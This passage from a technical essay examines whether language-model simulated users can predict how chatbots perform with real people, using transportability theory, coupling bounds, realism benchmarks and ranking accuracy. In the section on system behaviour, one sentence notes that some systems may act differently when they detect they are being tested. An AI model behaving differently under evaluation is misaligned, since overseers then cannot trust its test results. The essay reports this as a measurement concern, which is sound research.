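| Other users | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The simulated score is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74%. With the real shares, the score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62%. If the assumption is right, the system scores 62% with real users, and the simulation overestimated it by 12 points because it had too few terse users.

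Choosing z is harder than applying the formula. If real customers also bring harder problems than simulated ones, z must include the task as well as the trait. It must also measure the same thing in both populations, and Pearl and Bareinboim show that a shared label doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that age determines how people respond to a treatment, but the researchers recorded only language skills. A New Yorker with a given level of skill may be much older or younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same level, so matching them on skill doesn't make them comparable. "Terse" could have the same problem. A prompt that tells a language model to keep its messages short may produce an attentive customer who writes briefly, whereas a real customer may be terse because they are distracted, for example while boarding a plane.

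Measuring terseness from the opening message is safer than counting words in the whole conversation, because the user writes the opening message before the system has replied. After that, the system affects how much people type. A system that asks yes-or-no questions will get one-word answers even from talkative people. Counting words in the whole conversation therefore breaks the last step of the derivation. The formula would then need P*(z | do(a)), the share of users who are terse *with this system*, which logs from an older system don't provide.

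### If the response mechanism differs

Now add a selection node to the user's turns. Suppose that when real terse users try the invented system, only 35% succeed instead of the simulated 50%, while the other users succeed 80% of the time as before. The true score is

0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 80 = 53%

The simulated score was 21 points too high. Reweighting removed 12 points but can't remove the other 9, because they come from an error in the 50% figure for terse users, which reweighting doesn't change. Assuming that 90% of real users are terse would also produce 53%, but that misstates the population, and the same weights would probably fail for the next system. Dividing terse users into finer types could help only if the simulation already included the type that does worse and that type behaved realistically.

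There is good evidence that this node belongs in the diagram. When Seshadri and colleagues had different language models play the same customers, the system's success rate moved by nearly nine points. The customers' stated traits hadn't changed, so the difference came from how the models filled in and acted out the part. The score gap that Zhou and colleagues measured is weaker evidence, because their participants may have differed from the simulated customers in traits as well as in response mechanism.

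With a node on the response mechanism, trait shares and simulated scores no longer determine the answer. Researchers need to know what real people type. For a user with traits z and a given task, the probability of a whole conversation with system a is a product over its turns:

P*(conversation | do(a), task, z) = Π_t P*(user turn t | conversation so far, task, z) × P(system turn t | conversation so far, a)

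Researchers can get the system's part of the product by running the system, but the user's part has to come from real people. Those people don't necessarily have to talk to system a. If a person's next message depends only on the task, the person's traits and what both sides have said, researchers can learn the response mechanism from conversations with an older system and combine it with the new system. This would justify training a simulator on real logs, as Naous and colleagues did with UserLM-8b. The approach works only where the old conversations resemble the new ones. For example, logs from a text chatbot don't show how customers respond when a new system offers to phone the airline for them.

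A successful check in one setting doesn't show that simulated and real people will respond alike in another. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise the practice of showing that a language model's answers match people's in one experiment and then relying on the model in a related one. They argue that such checks can't rule out systematic bias in the new setting, and prefer statistical methods that correct the model's answers with human data from the same study.

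### If the system behaves differently

A selection node can also point to the system's side. Pearl and Bareinboim show that it can be ignored if it points only to the *choice* of system. Customers who pick a chatbot may differ from those who phone, but those differences don't affect who uses which system when an experimenter assigns it.

A node on the system's *turns* is more serious, because reweighting the users can't correct for it. The live product may run a newer version of the model, wait longer for its tools, or use stored information from a customer's earlier conversations. Some systems may also behave differently because they detect that they are being tested. In each case, P(system turn | conversation so far, a) differs between simulation and real use.

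This difference is usually easier to deal with than a difference between simulated and real users, because the developer controls the system and can rerun the simulation with the live version and its real tools. To check whether the two versions still differ, the developer can take conversations from the live service, stop each one just before a system turn, and see how the test version replies. This check requires records of real conversations but no ratings or new participants.

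### If the rating differs

Suppose that simulated users write just as people do but rate the system more generously. The selection node then points only to the rating. The database outcome still transports from simulation because the conversations are unaffected, but the satisfaction score doesn't. To correct the score, researchers would need a sample of conversations rated by real users, varied enough to show how their ratings depend on what happened. They could then predict how people would rate the simulated conversations.

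An outcome can transfer perfectly from simulation to reality and still predict little about satisfaction. Zhou and colleagues' participants were about as likely to report success when the database check failed (70.6%) as when it passed (67%). Suppose, as a rough simplification, that people's judgments depend on the conversation only through that check. Then people would report success in 68.3% of conversations with a system that passes 63.6% of the time, and in 67.8% with one that passes 77.8% of the time. A 14-point difference in the simulated outcome would predict no improvement in what customers report, though the real relation is surely more complicated.

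If simulated users differ from real people both in how they respond and in how they rate conversations, as they did on τ-bench, a developer who wants to predict satisfaction needs real people to hold the conversations as well as rate them.

### Users who never appear in the simulation

The transport formula needs a simulated success rate for every kind of real user. If no simulated user is terse, P(y | do(a), terse) has no value, so there is nothing to reweight. Statisticians call this requirement *overlap* or *positivity*. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the conditions for transport and notes that no statistical method can recover the result for a group with no chance of being in the experiment.

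Even when the simulation leaves out some kinds of user, its results can still put bounds on the real success rate. For example, if the reweighted score is 62% for the kinds of user who do appear, and they make up 90% of real customers, the other 10% might all fail or all succeed, so the overall success rate is between 55.8% and 65.8%. Park and Lee derive bounds of this general kind, under the name *partial transportability*, for choosing between actions when an exact answer isn't available. Bounds are useful when the missing group is small, but if that group were half of all customers, the bounds in this example would be 50 points apart.

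Groups that are present but rare in the simulation cause a milder problem. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 simulated users are terse, compared with 60% of real ones. Those ten conversations then determine 60% of the reweighted score, which has a margin of error of about 19 points. With 200 terse users, the margin would be about 4 points.

Frattini and colleagues show the same instability with an invented population of 1,000 software engineers, of whom about 175 take part in an experiment on AI-assisted code review. Experienced engineers benefit less from the AI and are less likely to take part, so a plain comparison among participants greatly overestimated the population's average benefit over 50 repetitions. Reweighting the participants gave estimates that were close to the truth on average but varied a lot between repetitions. Fitting a model of how success depends on experience, then applying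 it to the whole population, was more accurate and more stable.

Researchers who use simulated users have an advantage here because they can generate another 500 terse customers overnight. This solves the problem only if the simulator can write tersely. GPT-4o almost never wrote very short messages as a customer, so more conversations from the same prompt would mostly add customers who write in full sentences. Labeling them "terse" in the prompt would make the overlap look complete even though the simulation still had few customers who write like real terse users.

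### Four dimensions, and a weaker aim

Political scientists face similar problems when they use a survey or laboratory experiment to predict how people will act outside it. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides external validity, meaning whether results hold beyond the experiment, into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. It also found that only 11% of experimental studies in a leading political science journal from 2015 to 2019 formally analysed external validity in the main text.

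Most of these correspond to a part of the conversation graph. Populations are the user traits, and treatments are the systems, including any difference between the tested version and the live one. Outcomes are the things measured, such as a database check used in place of customer satisfaction. Contexts are the settings, including whether the customer's own money is at stake. The response mechanism doesn't fit neatly under any one of them, because Egami and Hartman's framework allows the same person to respond differently in a new context, whereas a simulator replaces the person.

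Their distinction between populations and contexts is useful for judging a simulation. A characteristic that varies within the experiment belongs to the population, and researchers may be able to adjust for it by reweighting. For example, they can adjust for expertise if the simulation includes both novices and experts. A characteristic that never varies belongs to the context, and researchers can only assume that it acts through something they measured. If every simulated customer writes in English, the simulation contains no evidence about customers who write in Hindi.

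Egami and Hartman think that differences in treatments and outcomes are especially hard to correct once an experiment is over, and advise researchers to make both as close as possible to the real ones from the start. When even this isn't enough to predict the size of an effect, they suggest predicting only its sign, which here means predicting which of two systems is better.

To test whether the sign of an effect carries over, researchers deliberately vary the people, treatments, outcomes or contexts and check whether the sign stays the same. Applying the result to the real world requires a *range assumption*, which is that the true effect lies between the smallest and largest effects in the study. Under this assumption, if all the effects in the study are positive, the true effect must be too. For example, Egami and Hartman suggest that someone might reasonably apply the results of survey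 experiments from the United States and Denmark to Germany, which resembles Denmark politically and the United States in economic power. Requiring every effect to be statistically significant can be too strict, so they also provide a test of whether the effect is positive in at least a given number of the variations.

The range assumption is much weaker than S-admissibility, but it can still fail with simulated users. Imagine that system A beats system B by 12 points with a talkative simulator, 8 points with an average one and 3 points with a terse one. If real customers are terser than all three, the trend suggests that A's advantage with them could be below 3 points, and perhaps negative. Adding five more talkative simulators would make the result look more robust without making the assumption more plausible. A better test would include simulated users who are more difficult than almost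 any real customer, so that real people fall inside the range. Researchers would need to check that these users really are difficult, because Zhou and colleagues found that a prompt alone may not make them so.

Language models may also produce an effect where people show none. Hullman and colleagues describe a comparison that repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that hadn't been significant with people. A developer who sees a clear winner among simulated users may therefore find no difference among real ones.

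### Do a language model and a person share a causal graph?

A selection diagram assumes that both populations have the same graph and differ only in some of its mechanisms. That is reasonable for Los Angeles and New York, but arguably not for people and language models. A person has traits before the conversation begins, whereas a language model has only a prompt that mentions some of them. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the model fills in the rest from the whole conversation, including the system's turns, so the system can change the simulated user's implied traits. A graph of the simulated user would then need an arrow from the system's turns to the user's traits, which a graph of a real person would not have for traits such as age or education.

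Drawing the graph at the level of what each side types answers part of the objection. A person and a simulator both receive a message and return one. If a person's reply depends on an email in their inbox and the simulator's doesn't, the graph can include the arrow from the email, and a selection node can mark that the simulator ignores it. The traits stated in the prompt are fixed from the start, as a person's are. The traits the model makes up along the way can count as part of its response mechanism. This keeps the diagram usable, but it requires a selection node on the user's turns, and reweighting doesn't work with a selection node there. Pearl and Bareinboim exclude from their theory cases where the two populations have arrows in opposite directions.

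A more ambitious reply uses *causal abstraction*, the study of maps between causal models, often from a detailed model to a coarser one. For example, a map might turn both "please could you cancel my order" and "cancel it" into the move "asks to cancel". The map is exact if intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching intervention in the coarse model. If a person and a simulator both had exact maps to the same coarse model, the differences in their inner workings wouldn't matter for any question that the coarse model could answer.

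*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to transport. The aim is to find a single map that turns the results of every intervention in one population into the results in the other, instead of deriving a separate formula for each question. If such a map exists, the answers to all the questions carry over at once. If not, the method finds the best approximate map and uses that map's remaining error to calculate an interval that must contain the true answer, provided the two populations' mechanisms differ by no more than a stated amount.

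This only partly answers the objection. Felekis and colleagues assume that the two populations share the same variables, graph and interventions, and that researchers know which mechanisms differ, which is what the critic disputes. Their method also doesn't use maps that merge many variables into one, although the wider theory of abstraction includes them. They tested the method on synthetic data and an ecological dataset, not on conversations.

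The intervals are still the more useful part for simulated users, and total variation distance gives a simple version of them. In the invented example, suppose we could show that the distance between simulated and real conversations was at most 0.2 for terse users and 0.1 for others. The success rates could then differ by at most 20 and 10 points, so the real score would lie within 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 points of the reweighted 62%. The interval from 46% to 78% contains the true 53%. It is wide because it allows for differences between the simulated and real response mechanisms, which the 62% estimate alone does not.

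Justifying the 0.2 and the 0.1 requires conversations with real people. The distance would probably be close to 1 if it were measured on the exact words, because language models write so differently from people, and the interval would then run from 0% to 100%. It could be much smaller if it were measured on coarse moves such as "asks to cancel". But merging messages in this way is safe only if the system treats them alike, and current systems sometimes don't, as in the two brain haemorrhage conversations in Bean and colleagues' study.

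## Does a more lifelike simulator give more trustworthy results?

If simulated users chose every message exactly as real users do, the score gap would be zero for any outcome that the conversation determines. No simulator is that accurate, so developers need to know how much a small difference in behaviour can change a score, and whether the usual tests of realism measure that difference.

### How small errors add up

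Suppose that on a given task, whatever the conversation so far, the total variation distance between the distributions of a simulated user's next turn and a real user's is at most e. We can then use a method called *coupling* to limit the score gap. We imagine two conversations running side by side, one with each kind of user, and keep them identical for as long as the probabilities allow.

In the earlier example, a system asks for an order number. Real customers give it, have lost it or change the subject with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while simulated customers do so with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%. Adding the smaller probability for each reply gives an overlap of 50 + 10 + 10 = 70%, so we can draw the real and simulated replies jointly so that they match 70% of the time and each keeps its own probabilities. In general, two draws can match with a probability of 1 minus the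 total variation distance between their distributions, and here that probability is at least 1 − e.

If the first user turns match, the system has received the same message in both conversations, so we can give it the same reply in both. The second user turns then match with a probability of at least 1 − e, and so on. After n user turns (counting the decision to leave as a turn), the conversations are still identical with a probability of at least (1 − e)^n. Identical conversations on the same task get the same result, so only those that have split can contribute to the score gap:

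|V_S(a) − V_H(a)| ≤ 1 − (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.03 and eight user turns, the success rates could differ by up to about 22 points. To guarantee a gap below 5 points, e would have to be about 0.006. This is the worst case, in which every split turns a failure into a success or every split does the reverse. Most splits probably don't change the outcome.

The bound is useless if we measure e on exact wording. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to tell real shoppers' conversations from simulated ones, and it was right 99% of the time. On a roughly even mix of the two, that accuracy implies a total variation distance of about 0.98 between whole conversations, so the bound would allow almost any score gap. Even a simple classifier using only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time.

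A coarser description would record only the user's *moves*, such as "gives the order number", "rejects the item" or "leaves". The same argument then works if the moves determine the outcome and the system responds to each move in the same way however the user words it. The second condition can be relaxed. Compare any simulated and any real conversation that have consisted of the same moves so far, and let e be the largest difference in the user's next move and d the largest difference in the system's. The bound becomes

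1 − [(1 − e)(1 − d)]^n

With e = 0.03, d = 0.02 and eight turns, it is about 33 points. A developer can roughly estimate d without recruiting anyone, by replacing simulated messages with real ones that make the same move, taken from old logs, and checking whether the system reacts differently. Estimating e is harder because it requires people's reactions to what the new system does.

### Resemblance on average

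Most realism tests compare total behaviour over many conversations, but these totals can match even when real and simulated users react to the system very differently. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 10% of its turns. Real users complain after every mistake and never otherwise, while simulated users complain after a random 10% of turns. Both groups complain equally often, but right after a mistake their probabilities of complaining differ by 0.9. If a new system makes mistakes in 30% of its turns, real users will complain three times as often, while simulated users will complain no more than before.

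Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, built a test of this averaging kind called realsim. They collected about 1,000 real conversations with chatbots on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to poem writing, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o-mini. They then compared real and simulated users on eight dimensions. For four of these they report total variation distances, including what users were trying to do (intent), how they responded to the chatbot (feedback) and what they revealed about themselves (identity). The table shows five of the simulators:

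| Simulator | Intent | Feedback | Emotion | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2, persona written for the task | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.92 |

The prompted models gave much more positive feedback than people and disclosed more about their lives. Giving them a persona such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" made them disclose even more, and GPT-5.2 with such personas wrote 2,102 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with and may make chatbots look better than they are. They did not measure whether the chatbot performed better with simulated users.

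UserLM-8b came closest on three of the four dimensions, though it had an advantage because many of the real conversations came from WildChat, the public collection it was trained on. On emotion, its overall totals were nearly right and ranked second closest, but it was the worst of the seven at matching how each emotion varied by subject. Across the 16 subjects, the correlation between how often real and simulated users expressed an emotion was 0.47 for UserLM-8b and 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with tailored personas. For instance, real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM-8b did not reproduce this difference.

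*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* made a larger comparison, of 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations. A language model described each user's behaviour, including how the user made requests, gave background and responded to answers. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how real and simulated users were spread across them using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 0.411 on writing (UserLM-8b, which again had the advantage of its training data).

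Gemini 3.1 Pro was good at reproducing users who reject a solution or ask for an alternative. It rarely produced terse, businesslike users and produced too many who offered thanks and greetings. Larger models didn't reliably behave more like people, but mixing different simulators sometimes helped. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the divergence to 0.226.

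These descriptions were meant to leave out surface features such as vocabulary, but they are still too detailed for the coupling bound. A simple classifier could tell from them whether a user was real at least 90.9% of the time, which implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82. When the researchers compared the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users. They treat this closeness as an artefact of shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible. Even so, the measured gap depends heavily on how researchers describe behaviour, and neither the descriptions nor the raw conversations were chosen to capture what a system under test responds to.

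In both studies, the real and simulated users also talked with different chatbots. The real users had talked with whichever chatbots the public collections covered, while the simulated ones talked with GPT-4o-mini in one study and Qwen3.5 in the other. If the newer chatbot gave better answers, real users might have thanked it more often too. Some of the measured gap may therefore be a normal reaction to a different chatbot.

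### Does realism predict the outcome?

Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, separate the goal of behaving like real users from the goal of predicting how well a system will do with them. They ranked simple statistical simulators on both goals. Each simulator picked its next move at random, with probabilities estimated from one of five collections of conversations. The rankings were negatively correlated in six of ten comparisons, about what we would expect if the goals were unrelated. The experiment is weak evidence about real users, since a formula with hand-picked weights decided which conversations had succeeded, but it shows that a simulator can be better on one goal and worse on the other. Zhou and colleagues, who had real success rates to compare against, found that their persona prompt made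 simulated customers more human in some ways but made their predictions worse.

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users realistic by copying individual people. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, each with up to 15 instructions about how one user writes and, where possible, examples from that user's messages. One instruction is to repeat words for emphasis, as in "the most the most famous food". GPT-4o judged whether simulated conversations matched the original user's on five dimensions. Profiles raised the match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. On linguistic style, the rate rose from 6.2% to 26.2%, so the simulator usually failed to write like the person even with examples to copy.

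They also gave randomly chosen profiles to simulated customers on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the system. Averaged over six simulator models, the success rate fell by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect ranged from a 15.5-point fall to a 7.3-point rise, and it varied so much between models that neither average differs clearly from zero. Some of the failures show why d in the bound is not zero. One customer asked for compensation and received a $150 certificate. When given a profile that called for writing in capitals, the same customer typed "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the system took it as a request to cancel.

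Zhu and colleagues call the profiles a realistic stress test, but no people did the τ-bench tasks in their study, so we don't know whether the lower scores are more accurate. Unrealistic behavior can lower scores too. The original τ-bench instructions sometimes tell the customer to be "extremely distraught", which led Llama 3 to type stage directions such as "*sobbing*". The average retail success rate was 61.4% with those instructions and 64.9% with profiles based on real users.

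*TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result on a test of human-likeness. They trained a simulator on 8,040 real conversations between customers and merchants' service agents on a mobile app. The simulator first learned to imitate the customers' messages. It then talked with an assistant, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) rewarded it for gaining or losing interest at the same points as the real customer and for ending up equally interested. Judges saw 500 pairs of conversations, each with one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. They were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

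TRACER also predicted the outcome well. What the merchants wanted was for customers to leave their contact details, which 51.2% of real customers and 50.5% of simulated ones did. The versions from before and after the second stage show how loosely this is connected with seeming human:

| Simulator | Judges picked the real customer | Customers who left contact details |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | over 98% | 5.8% to 79.7% |
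| TRACER after imitation only | 61.8% | 12.2% |
| TRACER after both stages | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Real customers | – | 51.2% |

When TRACER had been trained only by imitation, judges found it far more human than any general-purpose model they saw. Yet its outcome rate was 39 points too low, and five of the six general-purpose models that Chen and colleagues tested came closer. Choosing the simulator that sounded most human would therefore have made the prediction worse.

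The overall rates match, but the simulator could still be wrong about particular kinds of customer. Chen and colleagues sorted the test conversations into 762 groups with similar customers and the same merchant, and within these groups the simulated and real rates differed by 16.5 points on average. This difference is not evidence of such errors, because each group has only about five real conversations and chance alone could produce a gap that large. In two sets of five coin flips, the share of heads differs by about 25 points on average.

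The more serious limitation is that these tests used the assistant the merchants already had, so they show little about how TRACER's customers would react to a new one. Chen and colleagues did have seven other assistants talk with both TRACER and human role-players, and the two rankings of the assistants agreed closely (rank correlation 0.955). That is better evidence of transfer than the judges' failure to spot the simulator, partly because people may miss differences that exist. In Meshi and colleagues' study, a language model given only instructions for spotting simulated shoppers was right 57% of the time, compared with 99% after training.

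### Meeting an unfamiliar system

Developers usually run a simulation because they have a new system and no human conversations with it. The simulator therefore has to react to things that never happened in its training data. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulator can reproduce old conversations perfectly and still miss an improvement completely.

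In one example, a shop's old system recommends one of two items at random. Customers buy the first item 80% of the time it is recommended and the second 20%, so half of all conversations end in a purchase. A developer labels each finished conversation "buys" or "doesn't buy" and trains a simulator to act out the label. With the old system, the simulated purchase rate matches the real one. The new system always recommends the first item, so real customers would buy 80% of the time. But the simulator still receives the "buys" label half the time, so the simulated rate stays at 50%.

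The label causes the problem because it contains information about what the old system did. "Easily frustrated" can also contain such information if an annotator wrote it after reading a conversation in which a bad chatbot frustrated the user. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator only traits that were fixed beforehand, such as low patience, or updating its state turn by turn from the conversation so far. Summaries of what a user wanted can have a similar problem. Naous and colleagues wrote the goals for UserLM-8b's training from finished conversations, so some may include requests that the old chatbot's replies had suggested.

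Meshi and colleagues designed ConvApparel to test reactions directly. They paid 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes with a chatbot, in 4,146 conversations. They randomly assigned 80% of the tasks to a good recommender and the rest to a deliberately bad one, which subtly misread requests, went off on tangents and searched the catalogue with only part of the information about each item. Participants reported frustration in 16% of ratings with the bad recommender, compared with 6% with the good one, and satisfaction in 23%, compared with 38%.

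The researchers then trained a simulator only on conversations with the good recommender and had it shop with the bad one. The table compares this simulator with a prompted simulator and with one trained on both kinds of conversation. Each number is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions for simulated and real shoppers, so 0 is a perfect match. This statistic can't be larger than the total variation distance.

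| Behaviour with the bad recommender | Prompted | Trained on both | Trained on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Words typed | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Criticising an item | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Accepting a recommendation | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The prompted simulator did worst on most measures. It typed an unrealistic amount even with the good recommender. But its distance from people grew when the recommender got worse, from 0.46 to 0.76 for words typed and from 0.25 to 0.84 for stating preferences, so it also reacted differently from people to the bad recommender. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), a summary of the study on Google's research site, describes the prompted shoppers as unnaturally polite and patient with the bad recommender.

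The trained simulator's success is harder to interpret. The version trained without data from the bad recommender matched people better on eight of eleven measures than the version trained with it, and worse on only one. Leaving out the most relevant data shouldn't help, so the most likely explanation is that results vary between training runs. If so, the smaller differences in the table mean little. Even the best simulator was off by 0.44 on the number of turns, whereas two groups of real shoppers who used the good recommender differed by 0.03.

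The evidence about simulated frustration is weaker still, because a language model had to judge it from the text. Its ratings exaggerated the difference between the recommenders and had a correlation of only 0.17 with the frustration shoppers reported, and human observers did no better.

Despite these problems, this kind of test comes closer than a comparison of totals to checking what transfer requires. The transport argument works only if the user's response to a given conversation stays the same when the system changes, and ConvApparel checks this at two points with real people. But one obviously bad recommender is a narrow test, because a company's next release is more likely to be slightly better than its last one, or to behave in a way customers haven't met before. Meshi and Goldman say it is still unknown how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good system.

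### Realistic answers, wrong effects

The largest test of whether realism predicts accuracy comes from survey experiments. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment on climate attitudes with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person saw one of 11 messages or exercises designed to change their views, or none. Three language models received each person's profile and the same material and predicted that person's answers. Li and Ji measured *statistical realism* by how close the predictions were to the person's actual answers, and accuracy by how close the predicted *treatment effect*, the average difference a message or exercise made to the answers, was to the real one.

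On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, about as much as those of simple regressions fitted to human data (23 to 24 points). But the models' predictions of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions'. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10, and two further experiments, with 20,785 people, also showed no consistent relationship between them.

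Choosing a prompt for its realism usually made estimates of the treatment effect less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts on people who had seen no message, as a researcher would have to do before running the real experiment. The most realistic prompt, which included answers from six similar people, increased the error in the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. When Claude 3 Haiku predicted how many trees people would earn through a tedious task, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that asked the model to reason from a person's values to their behaviour gave mixed results on realism but reduced the treatment-effect error in eight of the nine combinations.

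The weak correlation across countries is partly due to noise. With participants split among 62 countries and 12 groups, each group had only about 80 people per country. If answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, a measured effect would be off by nearly 4 points on average by chance alone, which would weaken any real correlation. Noise can't explain the result for prompts, because Li and Ji compared every prompt with the same human effects.

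This is because any error that the treated and untreated groups share cancels out, as it does in a comparison of two systems. A simulator that is 10 points too high in both groups still gets the effect right. One that is 5 points too high in one group and 5 points too low in the other is more realistic in each group, but its estimate of the effect is off by 10 points.

In a conversation study, switching from system A to system B is the treatment. Developers who choose the simulator that best matches their logs from system A are like a researcher who chooses a prompt using only the untreated group. They have checked the simulator only against users of system A, but the result also depends on how well it matches users of system B.

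But a conversation leaves less for the language model to guess. In the survey, the model had to predict how a message would change someone's mind, and nothing in the simulation could correct a wrong guess. In a conversation, the system being tested runs. If system B can't process refunds, even a very unrealistic simulated customer will discover this by asking for one. Realism probably matters least for faults like that, and most when the difference between two systems depends on how people respond, such as whether they follow advice or buy something.

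Li and Ji's results were also worst for behaviour. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with action among real people, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's predictions. A simulated shopper could similarly be too likely to buy shoes it has praised. This exaggerated link can't fully explain the errors, however, because the prompt about values raised the correlation to 0.75 and still gave the most accurate effects. The study also used small, older models and covered only one topic, so its exact numbers may not hold for current simulators.

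A direct test for conversations would have people use at least two systems, and check whether more realistic simulators better predict the difference in results. ConvApparel provides the data from people, but it compares only three types of simulator, and its bad recommender reduced people's acceptance of recommendations by just 10.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Answering the question would take more simulators, and systems whose results with people clearly differ.

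## Can simulated users show which of two systems is better?

Simulated scores can be wrong for two systems and still show which one is better, because any part of the score gap that both share cancels out. System A's lead over system B in simulation equals its real lead minus b(B) − b(A). If A is truly better with real people, simulation therefore puts A first only if

V_H(A) − V_H(B) > b(B) − b(A)

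A's real lead has to be larger than the extra boost that simulation gives B.

Suppose system A solves 60% of real customers' problems and system B solves 55%. If simulation overstates A's score by 5 points and B's by 15, the simulated scores are 65% and 70%, and the developer picks the worse system. The ranking reverses because simulation overstates B's score by 10 points more than A's, which is larger than A's real lead of 5 points.

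How often simulated users put two systems in the wrong order depends on how much the gap between simulated and real scores varies from system to system. Suppose the gaps are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The difference between two systems' gaps then has a standard deviation of about 7 points. Even with unlimited simulated conversations, the order would be wrong for about 39% of pairs whose true difference is 2 points, 24% of pairs that differ by 5 points, and 2% of pairs that differ by 15. The τ-bench studies that replaced the simulator with people can't be used to estimate the actual standard deviation, because each tested only one system that way.

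### Which systems have unequal gaps

Two releases of one chatbot that differ by a few lines of instructions probably have similar gaps between simulated and real results, since users will have much the same conversation with both. The gaps are more likely to differ when the systems require different things of the user. Zhou and colleagues point out that the number of clarifying questions a system asks and the way it handles errors affect how users behave.

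Suppose System A asks the customer three questions before it acts, and succeeds only if it gets a usable answer to each. System B acts on the customer's first message without asking anything, and succeeds only if that message contains everything it needs.

| | Simulated customers | Real customers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answer to any one question | 98% | 90% |
| System A succeeds (three usable answers) | 94% | 73% |
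| System B succeeds (complete first message) | 85% | 75% |

A beats B by 9 points in simulation, but real customers do slightly better with B. The simulator is only 8 points too cooperative on each question, but the error compounds over three questions.

The bias could also favour the system that guesses, because many simulated customers reveal too much at the start. If 90% of simulated first messages were complete but only 40% of real ones were, B's gap would be 50 points, and simulation would hide most of A's large advantage.

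A forgiving simulator also helps the system that makes more mistakes, and a simulator that reads every word helps the one that writes long answers. Tuning a system on the simulator is likely to inflate the gap too. It may also matter which model plays the user. Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success rate varied less between runs when another copy of GPT-4o played the customer (a standard deviation of 1.2 points) than when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did (3.3 points). They suggest that using similar models on both sides may make results more stable. If so, a comparison that uses GPT-4o as the customer wouldn't treat GPT-4o and a rival system alike.

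### What SimulatorArena's correlation of 0.7 means

The SimulatorArena data allow a more direct test, because people talked with nine systems instead of one. Dou and colleagues collected 450 tutoring conversations and 459 about writing a document, and people rated each from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user, and another version of GPT-4o rated the system.

In some versions the simulated user also had a profile, which GPT-4o wrote from the real person's conversation. The profile could cover what the person knew or wanted and more than 25 features of how they wrote and interacted, such as message length and how often they asked for clarification. A profile of interaction style alone worked best for tutoring, and a full profile worked best for documents.

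The headline result is a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 between simulated and human ratings. This statistic compares two rank orders, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. But the figure concerns neither single conversations nor whole systems. Dou and colleagues averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of a system with a difficulty level or type of document. They also report the correlation for single conversations and for the nine systems:

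| | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine systems | System pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 34 of 36 |
| Tutoring, interaction-style profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 31 of 36 |
| Documents, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 21 of 36 |
| Documents, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 23 of 36 |

The last column is the most useful for choosing between two systems. It is derived from another statistic they report, Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The tutoring simulators ordered most pairs as people did. The document simulator with a full profile got 23 pairs right, where guessing would get 18 on average.

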